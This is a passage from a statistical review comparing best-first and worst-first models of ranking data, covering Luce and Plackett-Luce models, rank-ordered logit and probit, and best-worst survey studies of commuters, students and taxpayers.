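Luce's formula predicts the sushi rankings slightly better worst-first than best-first, which surprised Ragain and Ugander. The gap of 0.11 means that the worst-first model gives a typical unseen ranking about 12% more probability. Blind guessing among the 3.6 million possible rankings would score 15.10, so the best-first model improves on guessing by 0.86 and the worst-first model by 0.97. The gap is small in absolute terms, but it is about an eighth of the best-first model's improvement over guessing and several times the standard errors.

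A possible cause is that respondents agreed more about the sushi they disliked than about the sushi they loved. That would explain why the last few places under elimination were slightly easier to predict than the first few under selection, even though the choice sets were equally large in both cases.

The election and Nascar results are weaker evidence for best-first ranking than the gaps of 0.33 and 6.0 suggest, because both datasets consist of top-k lists. Voters in Dublin North could list as many of the 12 candidates as they liked, and the Nascar data cover only the drivers who finished each race, usually 34 to 37 out of more than 70. The elimination model has to treat every set of listed candidates or finishers as equally likely, so unlike the selection model, it can't learn that some drivers rarely finish. This limitation alone could explain the gaps.

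Complete rankings make a fairer test. Besides the sushi data, Ragain and Ugander pooled ten smaller datasets containing 5,116 complete rankings. With Luce's formula, best-first scored 5.52 and worst-first 5.59 (lower is better), a difference within the margin of error. With the eight-dimensional context-dependent model, worst-first did better, scoring 5.17 against 5.54 for best-first. Neither direction is consistently better, and changing the choice model can change which one does better.

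The Nascar results for a choice model based on Markov chains should probably be set aside. The model scored 95.6 under selection and 170.8 under elimination. Random guessing would score about 145, so the elimination version did worse than guessing. This suggests a problem in fitting the model and gives little evidence about the effect of ranking direction.

These scores measure how well each model fits the whole collection of rankings, so we can't tell from them how people went about ranking. Each respondent ranked the ten sushi types only once, so the variation the model describes is mostly between people. For example, a group of 105 people could have completely fixed tastes, with 40 always ranking three items 1-2-3, 24 always ranking them 1-3-2, and the rest divided according to the worst-first column for weights 4, 2 and 1. The worst-first model would fit this group perfectly even if nobody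 in it had ever ranked by elimination.

### How far apart are the two kinds of model?

With more than two items and unequal weights, a best-first Luce model never exactly matches a worst-first one. But an analyst who uses the wrong direction can choose new weights, which might make up for most of the error. Ragain and Ugander therefore mapped the distance from each best-first model on three items to the nearest worst-first model. They used the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same group of rankings.

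Each point on the triangular map stands for one set of weights. The distance is zero at the centre, where all the weights are equal, and at the corners, where one item has almost all the weight, but it can be clearly above zero in between. For weights 4, 2 and 1, the worst-first model with the same weights is 0.076 away. Changing its weights to about 4.2, 2.5 and 1 reduces the distance to about 0.054, which removes less than a third of the mismatch. Maximum likelihood measures fit differently, so it gives different weights. Ragain and Ugander leave open how large the distance can get.

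They also argue that richer models have the same problem. They call a family of choice models reversible if every best-first model in it has a worst-first counterpart in the same family, possibly with different parameters, that gives every ranking the same probability. They claim that with four or more items, no family that includes all of Luce's models is reversible.

Their argument compares the rankings 1-2-3-4 and 1-2-4-3 under a best-first Luce model. The rankings differ only in the order of items 3 and 4, so their probabilities differ whenever those items have different weights. In a worst-first process, the labeller has already removed items 3 and 4 when deciding between 1 and 2, so that decision can't depend on which was removed first. Ragain and Ugander take the unequal probabilities as proof that the decision does depend on the order of removal, and conclude that no worst-first process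 could produce these rankings.

This last step is mistaken because it uses the probability of the whole ranking instead of the probability that item 1 is ahead of item 2, given how the ranking ends. With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the ranking 1-2-3-4 has a probability of 0.203 and 2-1-3-4 has a probability of 0.129, so item 1 is ahead of item 2 in 61.1% of rankings that end in 3-4. For rankings that end in 4-3, both probabilities are half as large, so the share is still 61.1%. The example therefore meets the condition and is not a counterexample.

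*Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations* (Csiszár, 2007) shows that this result was inevitable, because any ranking model built from successive best picks can also be built from successive removals if the removal probabilities can take whatever values are needed.

So the claim is false as stated. The family of all possible choice models includes Luce's models and is reversible. The unrestricted context-dependent model is also reversible when there are only three items, because it can then reproduce any set of positive ranking probabilities from either end. With four or more items it may well be irreversible, but showing this would take a different argument. In *Learning Rich Rankings*, which partly replaces the earlier paper, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) make only the more careful claim that elimination generically leads to a different family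 of ranking distributions "for a given family of choice models".

This also explains the sushi scores. A completely unrestricted choice model would fit any set of complete rankings equally well in both directions, so a gap between them can only come from the restrictions a particular model imposes. Luce's axiom is a severe restriction, and the gap of 0.11 disappears when the context-dependent model relaxes it. An unrestricted model isn't practical, however, because by Csiszár's count it would need 4,097 free parameters for ten items, nearly as many as there are respondents in the sushi survey.

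### Choosing elimination on purpose

Tran and colleagues deliberately chose the worst-first model to train a system that ranks web pages. The model has an advantage at the top of the list, and they point out that some real processes, such as knockout tournaments and certain buying decisions, work by elimination.

They derive their removal rule from random utilities with a Gompertz distribution. After a change of scale, this is the race between memoryless clocks, except that the first clock to ring now removes its item. An item with a low preference weight has a fast clock, so it tends to be removed early.

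The training data from Yahoo's competition contained 18,425 queries and about 426,000 documents, each described by 519 numerical features. Tran and colleagues combined both directions with three ways of computing a document's score: a linear formula, a large collection of decision trees, and a highway network, which is a deep neural network with gates that let information skip layers. They then ranked the documents for 1,520 new queries. The main measure was the expected reciprocal rank, which is high when a user who reads from the top soon finds a satisfying page.

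The worst-first model scored slightly higher than the best-first model with the linear formula (0.503 against 0.495), and its lead was almost the same with trees (0.506 against 0.497) and with the neural network (0.509 against 0.501). Switching from best-first to worst-first therefore helped slightly more than replacing the linear formula with a deep network, which added 0.006 for both ranking directions. With the linear formula, the switch raised the score by 1.62%, slightly more than the 1.56% that separated the top 20 of more than 1,500 teams in the competition.

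The consistency across scoring methods suggests that the advantage is real for this task, though all the large comparisons share one test set and the paper gives no error bars. The advantage also depends on the measure, which rewards getting the top of the list right. The documents had only five relevance grades, so many were tied, but both models need a strict order. The paper gives no rule for breaking ties, and with so many poor documents at the bottom, much of the best-first model's training may have gone into fitting an arbitrary order.

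### Letting the data choose the order

The extended Plackett-Luce model goes further and estimates the order in which the ranker fills the places. Mollica and Tardella (2022), in *Remarkable properties for diagnostics and inference of ranking data modelking*, give the example of a ranker with four items who fills last place, then first, then third, then second. To find the probability of a ranking, the analyst rewrites it in the order of filling and applies the standard Plackett-Luce formula. If the finished ranking is B, C, A, D, the ranker placed D, then B, then A, then C, so the ranking's probability is the one the formula gives for D, B, A, C.

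Best-first and worst-first ranking are the two extreme cases. Weights are harder to interpret for orders in between, because the model uses the same weights at every stage. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the places are filled in the order last, first, third, second. A large weight makes an item likely to take last place, but if it doesn't, the same weight makes it likely to take first. The most probable ranking is B, D, C, A, which doesn't follow the order of the weights in either direction. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020) point out in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model* that the link between weights and preferences is straightforward only for the pure forward and backward orders. A more natural model of someone who works from both ends would use an item's weight, v, for picks at the top and 1/v for removals at the bottom.

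Mollica and Tardella identify another drawback. Their four-item example behaves like a model of fixed scores plus independent noise only when the ranking is purely best-first or purely worst-first. Under any other order, how two of the items are ranked can depend on how the other two are ranked.

Finding the best order is also hard, because ten items allow 3.6 million orders. Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model*, cut this to 512 by assuming that each stage fills either the highest or the lowest free place. The search still tends to get stuck, because the meaning of the weights depends on the order. If the current weights measure liking, switching to an order that starts from the bottom makes the fit much worse until the weights change too. Mollica and Tardella therefore propose a new order and new weights together.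 They start the ranking from the top or the bottom with equal probability, then draw weights close to the observed shares of first or last places, respectively.

Johnson and colleagues keep all the possible orders and run several linked searches at once, so that the algorithm can jump between good solutions that lie far apart. They are also more cautious about what the estimated order means. They apply the extended model to Formula 1, among other things, where the data are the drivers' finishing positions and nobody fills places in any order. The model can still be fitted to such data and returns an estimated order, so they prefer to see the model as a flexible way of describing rankings.

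Mollica and Tardella (2022) are more hopeful that the model can uncover unusual ranking habits, and they offer tests of whether it suits the data. One test relies on the fact that items likely to be picked at the first stage are unlikely to be left for the last. If the model holds, there should be two places in the ranking for which sorting the items by how often they appear there gives opposite orders. This test can reveal a ranker who starts in the middle, but it can't by itself distinguish best-first from worst-first ranking, because first and last place have opposite orders either way.

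## Do lower ranks reveal the same preferences as first choices?

The sushi models gave each item one weight and used it at every stage of the ranking. Economists and marketing researchers have tested that assumption on rankings of products and policies since the early 1980s, and it often fails. When an analyst treats each ranking as a series of best-first choices, the choices near the top usually imply stronger preferences than those near the bottom. People may rank less carefully as they go down the list, or they may be consistent throughout and the model may assume the wrong kind of noise. Which explanation is right matters for the direction of ranking, because a worst-first task begins at the end of the list that looks least reliable.

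### Weights for features

Economists usually want to know how much people value features such as a lower fare or a shorter journey, rather than a weight for each item. They therefore calculate an option's score by multiplying each of its features by a coefficient and adding the results. The Plackett-Luce model with such scores is called the rank-ordered logit, or exploded logit. The *cmrologit* manual page for Stata, a widely used statistics package, illustrates the model with Dutch personnel managers who ranked fictitious job applicants. The coefficient for good grades, estimated from eight rankings for a research job, is 3.14, so the odds of preferring an applicant with good grades to an otherwise identical one with poor grades are e^3.14, or about 23 to one.

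The analyst splits a ranking of nine options into eight choices and treats each as a separate observation, which can make a survey much cheaper. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) reports simulations in which 100 full rankings of five options gave about as much precision as 300 first choices, if the model was correct.

The gain from using lower ranks is real only if the same coefficients apply at every stage of the ranking. An analyst can check this by fitting the model to first choices alone, then to the first two choices, and so on. If the model is right, the estimates should differ only by sampling error. A likelihood-ratio test checks this formally by comparing a model with one set of coefficients to one with a separate set for each stage.

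Another method multiplies all the coefficients at each stage by that stage's scale factor, which is 1 for the first choice. A factor of 0.5 at the third stage means that the features have half as much influence, relative to the noise, as they had on the first choice. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise would have the same effect.

### The shrinking coefficients

In 1982 the marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin noticed that using more ranks reduced sampling error, but the lower ranks seemed more random. They suggested testing whether the coefficients were equal across ranks and keeping only the first few ranks that passed. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile telephone options and found that the coefficients shrank towards zero as they included more ranks. They introduced the model with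 scale factors to allow for this. In the early 1990s Ben-Akiva and colleagues also found differences across ranks, but some of the constants for particular options grew while the other coefficients shrank.

The most detailed figures come from *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994). Interviewers visited about 300 Stockholm bus commuters at home and gave each of them three ranking tasks, on bus services, bus stops and the buses themselves. In each task, the interviewer put cards describing the best and worst possible options at opposite ends of a metre stick, and the commuter arranged nine more cards between them. The scale factors fell to about 0.2 by the last choice in all three tasks, as if the noise had become four or five times as large.

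Ignoring this decline also changed the relative value of the features. In the model without scale factors, avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as a 20% shorter journey, with coefficients of 0.56 and 0.53. With scale factors, the coefficients were 1.52 and 0.66, so avoiding a change was worth more than twice as much as the shorter journey.

Bradley and Daly worried that their method might have produced the decline by itself. They simulated commuters who were equally careful at every stage, fitted the same model, and got factors between 0.91 and 1.33 with no downward trend. They took this as strong evidence that real people decide differently at different points in a ranking. But they drew the simulated noise from the Gumbel distribution that the model assumes. The check therefore rules out a fault in the fitting procedure, but it can't show what happens when the real noise has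 another shape.

Lower ranks can also differ from higher ones without signs of careless ranking. Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, analysed 413 physicians' rankings of eight kinds of life support by how likely they were to withdraw each, starting with the most likely. The coefficients for the first four ranks differed clearly from those for the rest (a chi-squared statistic of 74.3 with 7 degrees of freedom). Careless ranking should pull the later coefficients closer together, but the standard deviation fell only slightly, from 0.81 for the first four ranks to 0.77 for the rest. Most of the difference seemed to be a shift in the position of one item, antibiotics.

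Allison and Christakis add in a footnote that differences between people can produce such a pattern even if nobody's preferences change during the task. Suppose half the respondents give A, B and C weights of 8, 1 and 1, the other half give them weights of 1, 8 and 1, and everyone follows Luce's formula exactly. B is the first choice of 45% of respondents and C of 10%, so the odds of B over C are 4.5 to one. But eight ninths of the people who pick A first belong to the first group, which is indifferent between B and C, so the odds of B over C among everyone who picks A first are only about 1.2 to one. An analyst who assumed that everyone had the same weights would conclude that the second choices were nearly random.

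### Consistent people who look careless

Yan and Yoo show that assuming the wrong noise distribution has a similar effect even when everyone has the same underlying scores. In their example, each respondent forms one impression of each of three options and ranks them accordingly, so the second choice is as careful as the first. The options have scores of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The noise has the same variance as in the standard model but is uniform, so all values within a fixed range are equally likely.

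The rankings 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1 then have frequencies of 44, 20, 20, 5, 5 and 2 out of 96. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options would be the same in first choices as in second choices. Here they are not:

| Comparison | Odds in first choices | Odds in second choices, once the third option has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 64 to 25 (2.6) | 5 to 2 (2.5) |
| 1 over 3 | 64 to 7 (9.1) | 20 to 5 (4.0) |
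| 2 over 3 | 25 to 7 (3.6) | 44 to 20 (2.2) |

This happens because uniform noise has a maximum and lacks the Gumbel distribution's long right tail. Option 3 therefore comes first less often than the logit model predicts from its score, so the model underestimates option 3. The distortion is smaller when only one other option remains. The estimated scores of options 1 and 2 are 2.21 and 1.27 from first choices alone, and 1.85 and 0.88 from full rankings.

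Fitting the model to full rankings also makes it worse at predicting first choices. A logit fitted to first choices reproduces their frequencies exactly in this example, even though its assumption about the noise is wrong. A logit fitted to full rankings predicts that option 3 will come first 10.3% of the time, when the true figure is 7.3%.

Yan and Yoo then simulated surveys of different sizes. With 500 respondents and uniform noise, the usual test rejected equal coefficients in 79% of the simulated surveys, and the average scale factor for the second choice was 0.65. With Gumbel noise, the rejection rate was the intended 5%. A larger simulation used realistic coefficients from a survey about electricity suppliers, with four options per choice and normal noise. The scale factors fell to 0.75 for the second choice and 0.59 for the third, a drop that an analyst who didn't know how the data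 were generated would have wrongly attributed to the respondents.

To check whether normally distributed noise alone could explain the Stockholm results, we can calculate the scale factors a logit model would give when the options' scores are close together. The factor at each stage is proportional to the gap between the expected noise of the option picked and the average expected noise of those remaining. With nine options, the top one is on average 1.49 standard deviations above the mean and the other eight average 0.19 below it, a gap of 1.67. For the last choice, between the eighth and ninth options, the gap is only 0.55. The last choice's factor relative to the first is 0.55/1.67, or 0.33, even though the calculation assumes no careless ranking. The same calculation for three options gives 0.67, which matches Yan and Yoo's simulations.

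| Choice | Bus services | Bus stops | Buses | Careful ranking, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The first three columns are Bradley and Daly's estimates. Normally distributed noise could account for much of the decline in the bus services task, but not for all of it in the other two. Yan and Yoo found that the effect weakens as differences in score grow, so the last column is probably close to the largest effect normal noise could have. The commuters had strong views about the buses themselves, especially about getting a seat, which makes the factors of 0.13 to 0.19 in that task even harder to explain this way. The remainder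 could be due to carelessness, differences in taste between commuters, or a noise distribution further from the Gumbel.

### Replacing the Gumbel noise

The rank-ordered probit combines scores built from features with Thurstone's normal noise, so it is reversible. Its probabilities don't split into a product of separate choices, because each pick carries information about the noise in the remaining options. The probability of the whole ranking has to be computed at once, which was slow until recently. The model doesn't require Luce's axiom, and Stata's *Intro 6* notes that the noise can also be correlated between options, which would suit near-duplicates such as the red and yellow buses.

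In *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues compared logit and probit models on simulated rankings of eight options. They generated 50 datasets of 500 rankings for each of four noise distributions, then fitted both models to the first choice, the first two choices, and so on up to all seven. With normal, uniform or logistic noise, adding ranks shrank the logit coefficients much more than the probit coefficients. It also made the logit worse at predicting first choices. With Gumbel noise, the logit coefficients were stable but the probit coefficients grew. So the probit can also be wrong, and would then make the lower ranks look more reliable than the first choice.

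Nair and colleagues also fitted both models to two real surveys. In one, 91 Dutch students ranked six platforms for computer games. At a lenient 10% significance level, the logit's scale factors differed significantly from 1 at the second, fourth and fifth choices, while none of the probit's did. Nair and colleagues say this very strongly implies a fault in the logit model rather than in the rankings. That seems too confident for a sample of 91 students, especially as the probit's factors were also all below 1 and tended to decrease at lower ranks.

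The other survey, which is more informative, contains 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by minibus operators in Hong Kong. The probit fitted better than the logit, and its scale factors were much closer to 1, though still significantly below 1 at the 5% level. Some loss of reliability therefore seems to remain after changing the noise distribution, and the logit overestimates it.

In both surveys, models with scale factors, which allow for noisier lower ranks, were worse at predicting which option a respondent would put last. This would matter to a developer who uses rankings to identify the worst chatbot answers, even if the scale factors improved the overall fit.

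### Reading the same rankings from the bottom

Which part of a ranking looks careless depends on the direction of analysis. If an analyst splits Yan and Yoo's uniform-noise rankings worst-first, respondents remove option 2 rather than option 1 at odds of 25 to 7 when all three options are present, but at odds of only 44 to 20 once option 3 has gone. The same rankings now look careless at the top of the list instead of the bottom.

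Stata's manual warns users that reversing a ranking does more than flip the signs of the coefficients. It demonstrates this with the eight research-job rankings, leaving out the applicants whom the managers had not ranked:

| Feature of the applicant | Best-first coefficient | Worst-first coefficient, sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 1.98 | 1.21 |
| Education fits the job | −0.16 | 0.12 |
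| Internship | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One year of work experience | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Board experience | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Good grades are worth 85% as much as a year of work experience in the best-first fit and 56% as much in the worst-first fit. Eight rankings are too few to estimate either figure well, but both fits use the same rankings, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

The manual describes such differences as usually unimportant and gives no general advice on which direction to use. In this example the best-first model fits better: the eight rankings together are about 5.5 times as probable under it as under the worst-first model. This is weak evidence about the shape of the noise, and it tells us little about whether the managers started with the best or the worst option.

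In *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings*, Bergland (1993) proposed asking people to rank only their few best and few worst options, since the literature suggested that complete rankings were hard to obtain and unstable lower down. He derived the best-first probability of such a list by adding up the probabilities of all the possible orders of the middle options. But he called the lack of reversibility a major obstacle to using the worst options, because the results would depend on an arbitrary choice between best-first and worst-first ranking.

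### Telling the explanations apart

Rankings collected in one direction may not settle the dispute. Suppose Yan and Yoo's three scores are combined with Gumbel noise, and score differences count two thirds as much in the second choice as in the first. The six rankings then have frequencies of about 45, 22, 18, 4, 5 and 2 out of 96. Consistent respondents with uniform noise gave 44, 20, 20, 5, 5 and 2. An analyst would need roughly 2,000 rankings to distinguish these two sets, and more if the scores were unknown.

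Yan and Yoo suggest estimating the coefficients without specifying the noise distribution. If people rank consistently, these estimates should stay the same however many ranks the analyst includes, so a change would be better evidence of inconsistency than the usual test provides. They report that Hausman and Ruud had tried an early version, which worked for features measured on a continuous scale, and found some evidence of stability. Yan and Yoo later developed a more general method in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (2019).

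An experiment that randomised the direction of ranking would be more direct. Respondents who write down one impression of each option should give the same rankings under both instructions. If they tire, the bottom of the list should be less reliable when they start with the best option, and the top when they start with the worst. People may also find poor options hard to tell apart, or not care how they order them, which is easy to overlook if their answers are called "careless". The bottom would then be unreliable under both instructions, and a worst-first task would start with the hardest decisions.

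The Stockholm survey can't distinguish tiredness from indifference to poor options. The commuters could place the nine cards in any order, so the choice modelled as the eighth may not have been a commuter's eighth decision.

If tiredness is the cause, it could matter more than the difference between the two formulas. In the earlier example with weights 4, 2 and 1, a labeller who judges the remaining answers afresh and with equal care at each stage ranks the strongest answer first 57% of the time under best-first ranking and 61% under worst-first. Suppose instead that the second decision has only half the strength of the first, a drop similar to the largest one between first and second choices in Stockholm. The best-first figure stays at 57%, because the first decision settles it, but the worst-first figure falls to 53%. The weakest answer then comes last 53% of the time under best-first ranking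 and 57% under worst-first. In that case, a developer would do better to ask first for whichever answer matters more to identify, the best or the worst.

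## Surveys that ask people for the best and the worst option

If people rank the middle of a list unreliably, a survey can ask about the two ends first. In best-worst choice, respondents pick the best option from a set, then the worst of the rest, and keep alternating if the researcher wants a full ranking. The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed the method in 1987, according to the introduction to a book he later co-wrote about it. It has since spread through health, transport and marketing research. Its supporters argue that extremes are easier to identify than the second or third best option. Because respondents make both kinds of choice in one task, researchers can also check whether people apply the same preferences when they name the worst option as when they name the best.

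### How the answers become a ranking

Suppose a respondent picks A as the best of four options, removes D as the worst of the remaining three, and then prefers B to C. The usual model multiplies a best choice, a worst choice and another best choice:

P(A, B, C, D) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + v(C) + v(D)) × (1/v(D)) / (1/v(B) + 1/v(C) + 1/v(D)) × v(B) / (v(B) + v(C))

This order lies between pure best-first and pure worst-first, and its probabilities differ from both. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the ranking A, C, B, D has a probability of 0.102 under the best-worst model and 0.122 under the best-first model.

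With three options, a respondent makes only two choices. The second is between the two that remain, where direction makes no difference. Naming the best and then the worst therefore follows the best-first model, and naming the worst first follows the worst-first model.

Some surveys ask for the best and worst options on one screen and don't record which the respondent chose first. Analysts then often use the maximum-difference model, in which the probability of naming i as best and j as worst is proportional to v(i)/v(j). With three options, a best-worst pair determines the whole ranking, and this model is identical to the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, which is reversible.

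### The assumption behind pooling

Researchers collect worst choices mainly to get more data from each respondent. To estimate one set of weights from all the answers, they assume that worst choices follow the same scores as best choices, with the sign reversed. *Interpreting discrete choice models based on best-worst data* (Rose, 2013) explains that the analyst does this by multiplying every feature of an option by −1 when the question asks for the worst. *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* reviewed 119 studies in agricultural and environmental economics and found that 114 made this assumption without checking it.

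It can fail in two ways. Suppose commuters compare train services by journey time and fare, and service X is ten minutes faster than service Y but costs £1.50 more. The table gives the coefficients from best choices and two possible sets from worst choices, with the signs already flipped back:

| | Per minute saved | Per £1 saved | Value of a minute | Share preferring X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
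| Best choices | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20p | 62% |
| Worst choices, noisier | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20p | 56% |
| Worst choices, different relative weights | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10p | 38% |

In the second row, respondents have the same preferences but answer less consistently when choosing the worst option. Every coefficient halves, so a minute is still worth 20p, and a single scale factor for worst choices corrects for the difference. In the last row, a minute is worth only 10p, and most respondents now prefer the cheaper service. No scale factor can correct for this change, and pooling the answers produces weights that fit neither the best choices nor the worst choices.

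Researchers check for both problems with the same tests they use on ordinary rankings. These tests compare shared weights, with or without a scale factor, against separate weights for best and worst answers. Rose expects separate weights to usually fit better, because asking for the worst option frames the question negatively, and people have no particular reason to mirror the answers they would give to a positive question. He would pool the best and worst answers only after a test had shown that their relative weights match.

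### Holidays ranked in two formats

In *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) collected rankings in different formats from the same people, which gave them a rare chance to separate people's behaviour from the model. Over a month, 822 students at the University of Warsaw completed nine online sessions, each with 16 choices among four holidays that differed in price, length, accommodation and other features. In a third of the tasks, the students picked the best remaining holiday three times in a row. In another third, they picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the last two. In the rest, they chose at each step whether to name the best or the worst option. All students saw the same 144 tasks, but the format of each task varied between students.

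For each task, Giergiczny and colleagues counted how often each holiday took each place. Across the two fixed formats, the counts matched in 93.8% of cases for first place and 86.4% for complete rankings. These figures compare groups of students, so they don't show how often an individual student would repeat the same ranking. They are still high, since each format had about 265 rankings per task, and even two random samples of that size from one population, choosing among four equally popular holidays, would match in about 94% of cases.

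In chi-squared tests, Giergiczny and colleagues found no significant difference for any place in the ranking, but the tests look too lenient. They use about 575 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of holidays in all 144 tasks. The four counts in a task must add up to the number of students who ranked it, which leaves only 144 × 3, or 432, degrees of freedom. On that basis, the first-place statistic of 435.6 is still about what chance would produce, while the second and third places (578.9 and 604.8) probably do differ a little. The format may therefore have had a small effect on the middle of the ranking, but hardly any on the favourite.

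The estimated noise levels tell a different story at first. In the best-worst format the worst question appeared to be as reliable as the first question, whereas in the repeated-best format reliability fell at the second choice. Earlier researchers had read this pattern as evidence that people find the worst option easier to identify. But a full ranking can be split either way, so Giergiczny and colleagues analysed each set of rankings as if it had come from the other format:

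| Format the students used | Split used in the analysis | Scale factor, second choice | Scale factor, third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, best, best | Best, best, best | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Best, best, best | Best, worst, best | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Best, worst, best | Best, best, best | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Best, worst, best | Best, worst, best | 1.00 | 0.57 |

(The published table seems to swap two column headings. The order here follows the log-likelihoods and the differences that the paper reports elsewhere.)

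The scale factors depend on how the analysis splits each ranking into choices, and almost not at all on what the students did. Gumbel noise alone produces a similar pattern. If respondents form one impression of each of four options, and the scores are close together, a best-first analysis gives scale factors of 1, 1 and 1. A best-worst analysis of the same rankings gives 1 for the best option, 1.25 for the worst and 0.5 for the last choice. This makes the worst option seem easy to spot and the last choice seem careless, although the respondents took equal care throughout.

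The trade-offs barely changed with the format either. Giergiczny and colleagues calculated how much money the students would give up for each of 16 features. Only one amount differed significantly between the formats. Being a kilometre closer to a cultural site was worth 4.67 zlotys in the repeated-best format and 5.50 in the best-worst format. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 16 tests at the 5% level, and this one was no longer significant once they used the same split for both formats. They conclude that most of the differences between the formats come from the model rather than the students.

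The trade-offs changed between the stages of each format. Giving every stage its own weights improved the fit far more than scale factors alone. The likelihood-ratio statistics were 692 for repeated best and 648 for best-worst, on 38 degrees of freedom. Best-worst questions therefore didn't remove the instability that researchers had found in ordinary rankings. In the best-worst format, six of the 16 amounts were significantly higher in the first choice than in the worst choice, and two were lower.

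When the students could choose their own method, they picked the best option at every step in 73% of tasks. They alternated between best and worst, as in the fixed best-worst format, in 11%, and removed the worst option at every step in 1%. The 128 students who never varied their method all worked best-first. However, people may not decide in the order they click. Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, inferred from a statistical model of best-worst answers that people were more likely to settle on the worst option before the best.

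### Two surveys of British commuters

Giergiczny and colleagues' other two datasets come from surveys that asked for the best and worst of three options on one screen. In one, 916 rail commuters each judged eight sets of train services. In the other, 391 rail and bus commuters judged ten sets of routes. Nobody recorded which answer came first, so the analysts tried both orders and the maximum-difference model. Because there were three options, the comparison pits best-first, worst-first and reversible models against one another. The table gives their log-likelihoods, where a figure closer to zero means a better fit:

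| Model | Rail services | Route choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best, then worst (best-first) | −10,175.2 | −5,974.0 |
| Worst, then best (worst-first) | −10,159.5 | −5,962.6 |
| Both together (reversible) | −10,172.5 | −5,979.8 |

The worst-first model fits best in both surveys, but it gives a typical ranking only 0.2% to 0.3% more probability than the best-first model. When the models allowed the noise to differ between the best and worst questions, they fit the rail data equally well, and the worst-first model's lead on the route data grew from 11 to 35 log-likelihood points. These results are consistent with Dyachenko and colleagues' idea that people reject first, but as with the sushi rankings, the shape of the noise could produce the same pattern.

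The two surveys gave different results on whether best and worst choices can share one set of weights. In the rail survey, models with separate weights for best and worst choices fitted much better. Commuters put a higher value on time when they picked the best service and a higher value on a reserved seat when they picked the worst. In the route survey, the usual likelihood-ratio test also favoured separate weights, but a stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured a single set. Even so, crowding and the frequency of delays counted for more in worst choices, while the average length of a delay counted for more in best choices. Giergiczny and colleagues suggest that people looking for the worst route may pay more attention to whatever makes a journey unpleasant.

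### A randomised comparison

In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned Australian taxpayers to one of three tasks. Everyone saw 16 sets of three options, with each set containing two policies to reduce obesity and the option of no new policy. The policies differed in type, resulting obesity rate and cost, which ranged from $12 to $480 a year in extra tax. One group picked the best option and then the worst of the remaining two. Another picked the best and then the better of the remaining two. The third numbered all three options from most to least preferred.

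This design removes the ambiguity of the earlier studies. All three groups produced full rankings of three options, so Huls and colleagues could analyse them with the same best-first model. The second question also had only two options, and the best-first and worst-first formulas agree when there are only two. If people answer "which of these two is worse?" differently from "which of these two is better?", the direction of analysis can't be the cause.

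The table gives the extra yearly tax that respondents would accept for a fall of one percentage point in the obesity rate, with standard errors in brackets:

| Task | Respondents | First choices | Second choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, then worst | 997 | $5.77 (0.47) | $7.71 (0.87) |
| Best, then second best | 926 | $5.72 (0.59) | $6.69 (0.74) |
| Full ranking | 1,012 | $5.44 (0.48) | $6.40 (0.58) |

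The second choices imply larger amounts in every group, especially when respondents named the worst option. The gap between $7.71 and the other two groups' amounts is within sampling error. However, the weights for all the features, tested together, differed across the groups' second choices (likelihood-ratio statistic of 224.0, 68 degrees of freedom).

That test should be read with caution, because it also rejected equal weights for the first choices (132.2, again with 68 degrees of freedom), even though the first two groups had answered the same first question. Respondents may have approached that question differently because they knew what was coming next. Or the model may describe the variation between people poorly, so that the test rejects too easily, in which case some of the difference in second choices has the same cause.

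The difference in noise is more convincing. When Huls and colleagues fitted common weights to all three groups, first choices were about equally consistent across the groups. At the start of the survey, second choices were about 40% more consistent when people named the second best than when they named the worst. But consistency improved fastest for naming the worst, and if we extend the estimated trends to the 16th set, the 40% difference shrinks to about 6%. Lack of practice may therefore explain much of the inconsistency in naming the worst. It could also help reconcile these results with the Warsaw ones, since each student there did 48 best-worst tasks.

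Respondents didn't notice the problem. In the best-worst group, 59% found it easy to name the worst option, while only 49% of the second group found it easy to name the second best. Ranking all three options at once was the most popular task. 69% of the respondents who did it found it easy, and they were the least likely to say they would have preferred another method.

The worst answers also did little to improve precision. In the best-worst group, pooling both choices raised the standard error of the trade-off in the table from $0.47, with first choices alone, to $0.69. In the second group, pooling lowered it from $0.59 to $0.49. Huls and colleagues recommend asking only for the best option or, if a study needs more data, also asking for the second-best option or a full ranking.

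### Evidence for a single scale

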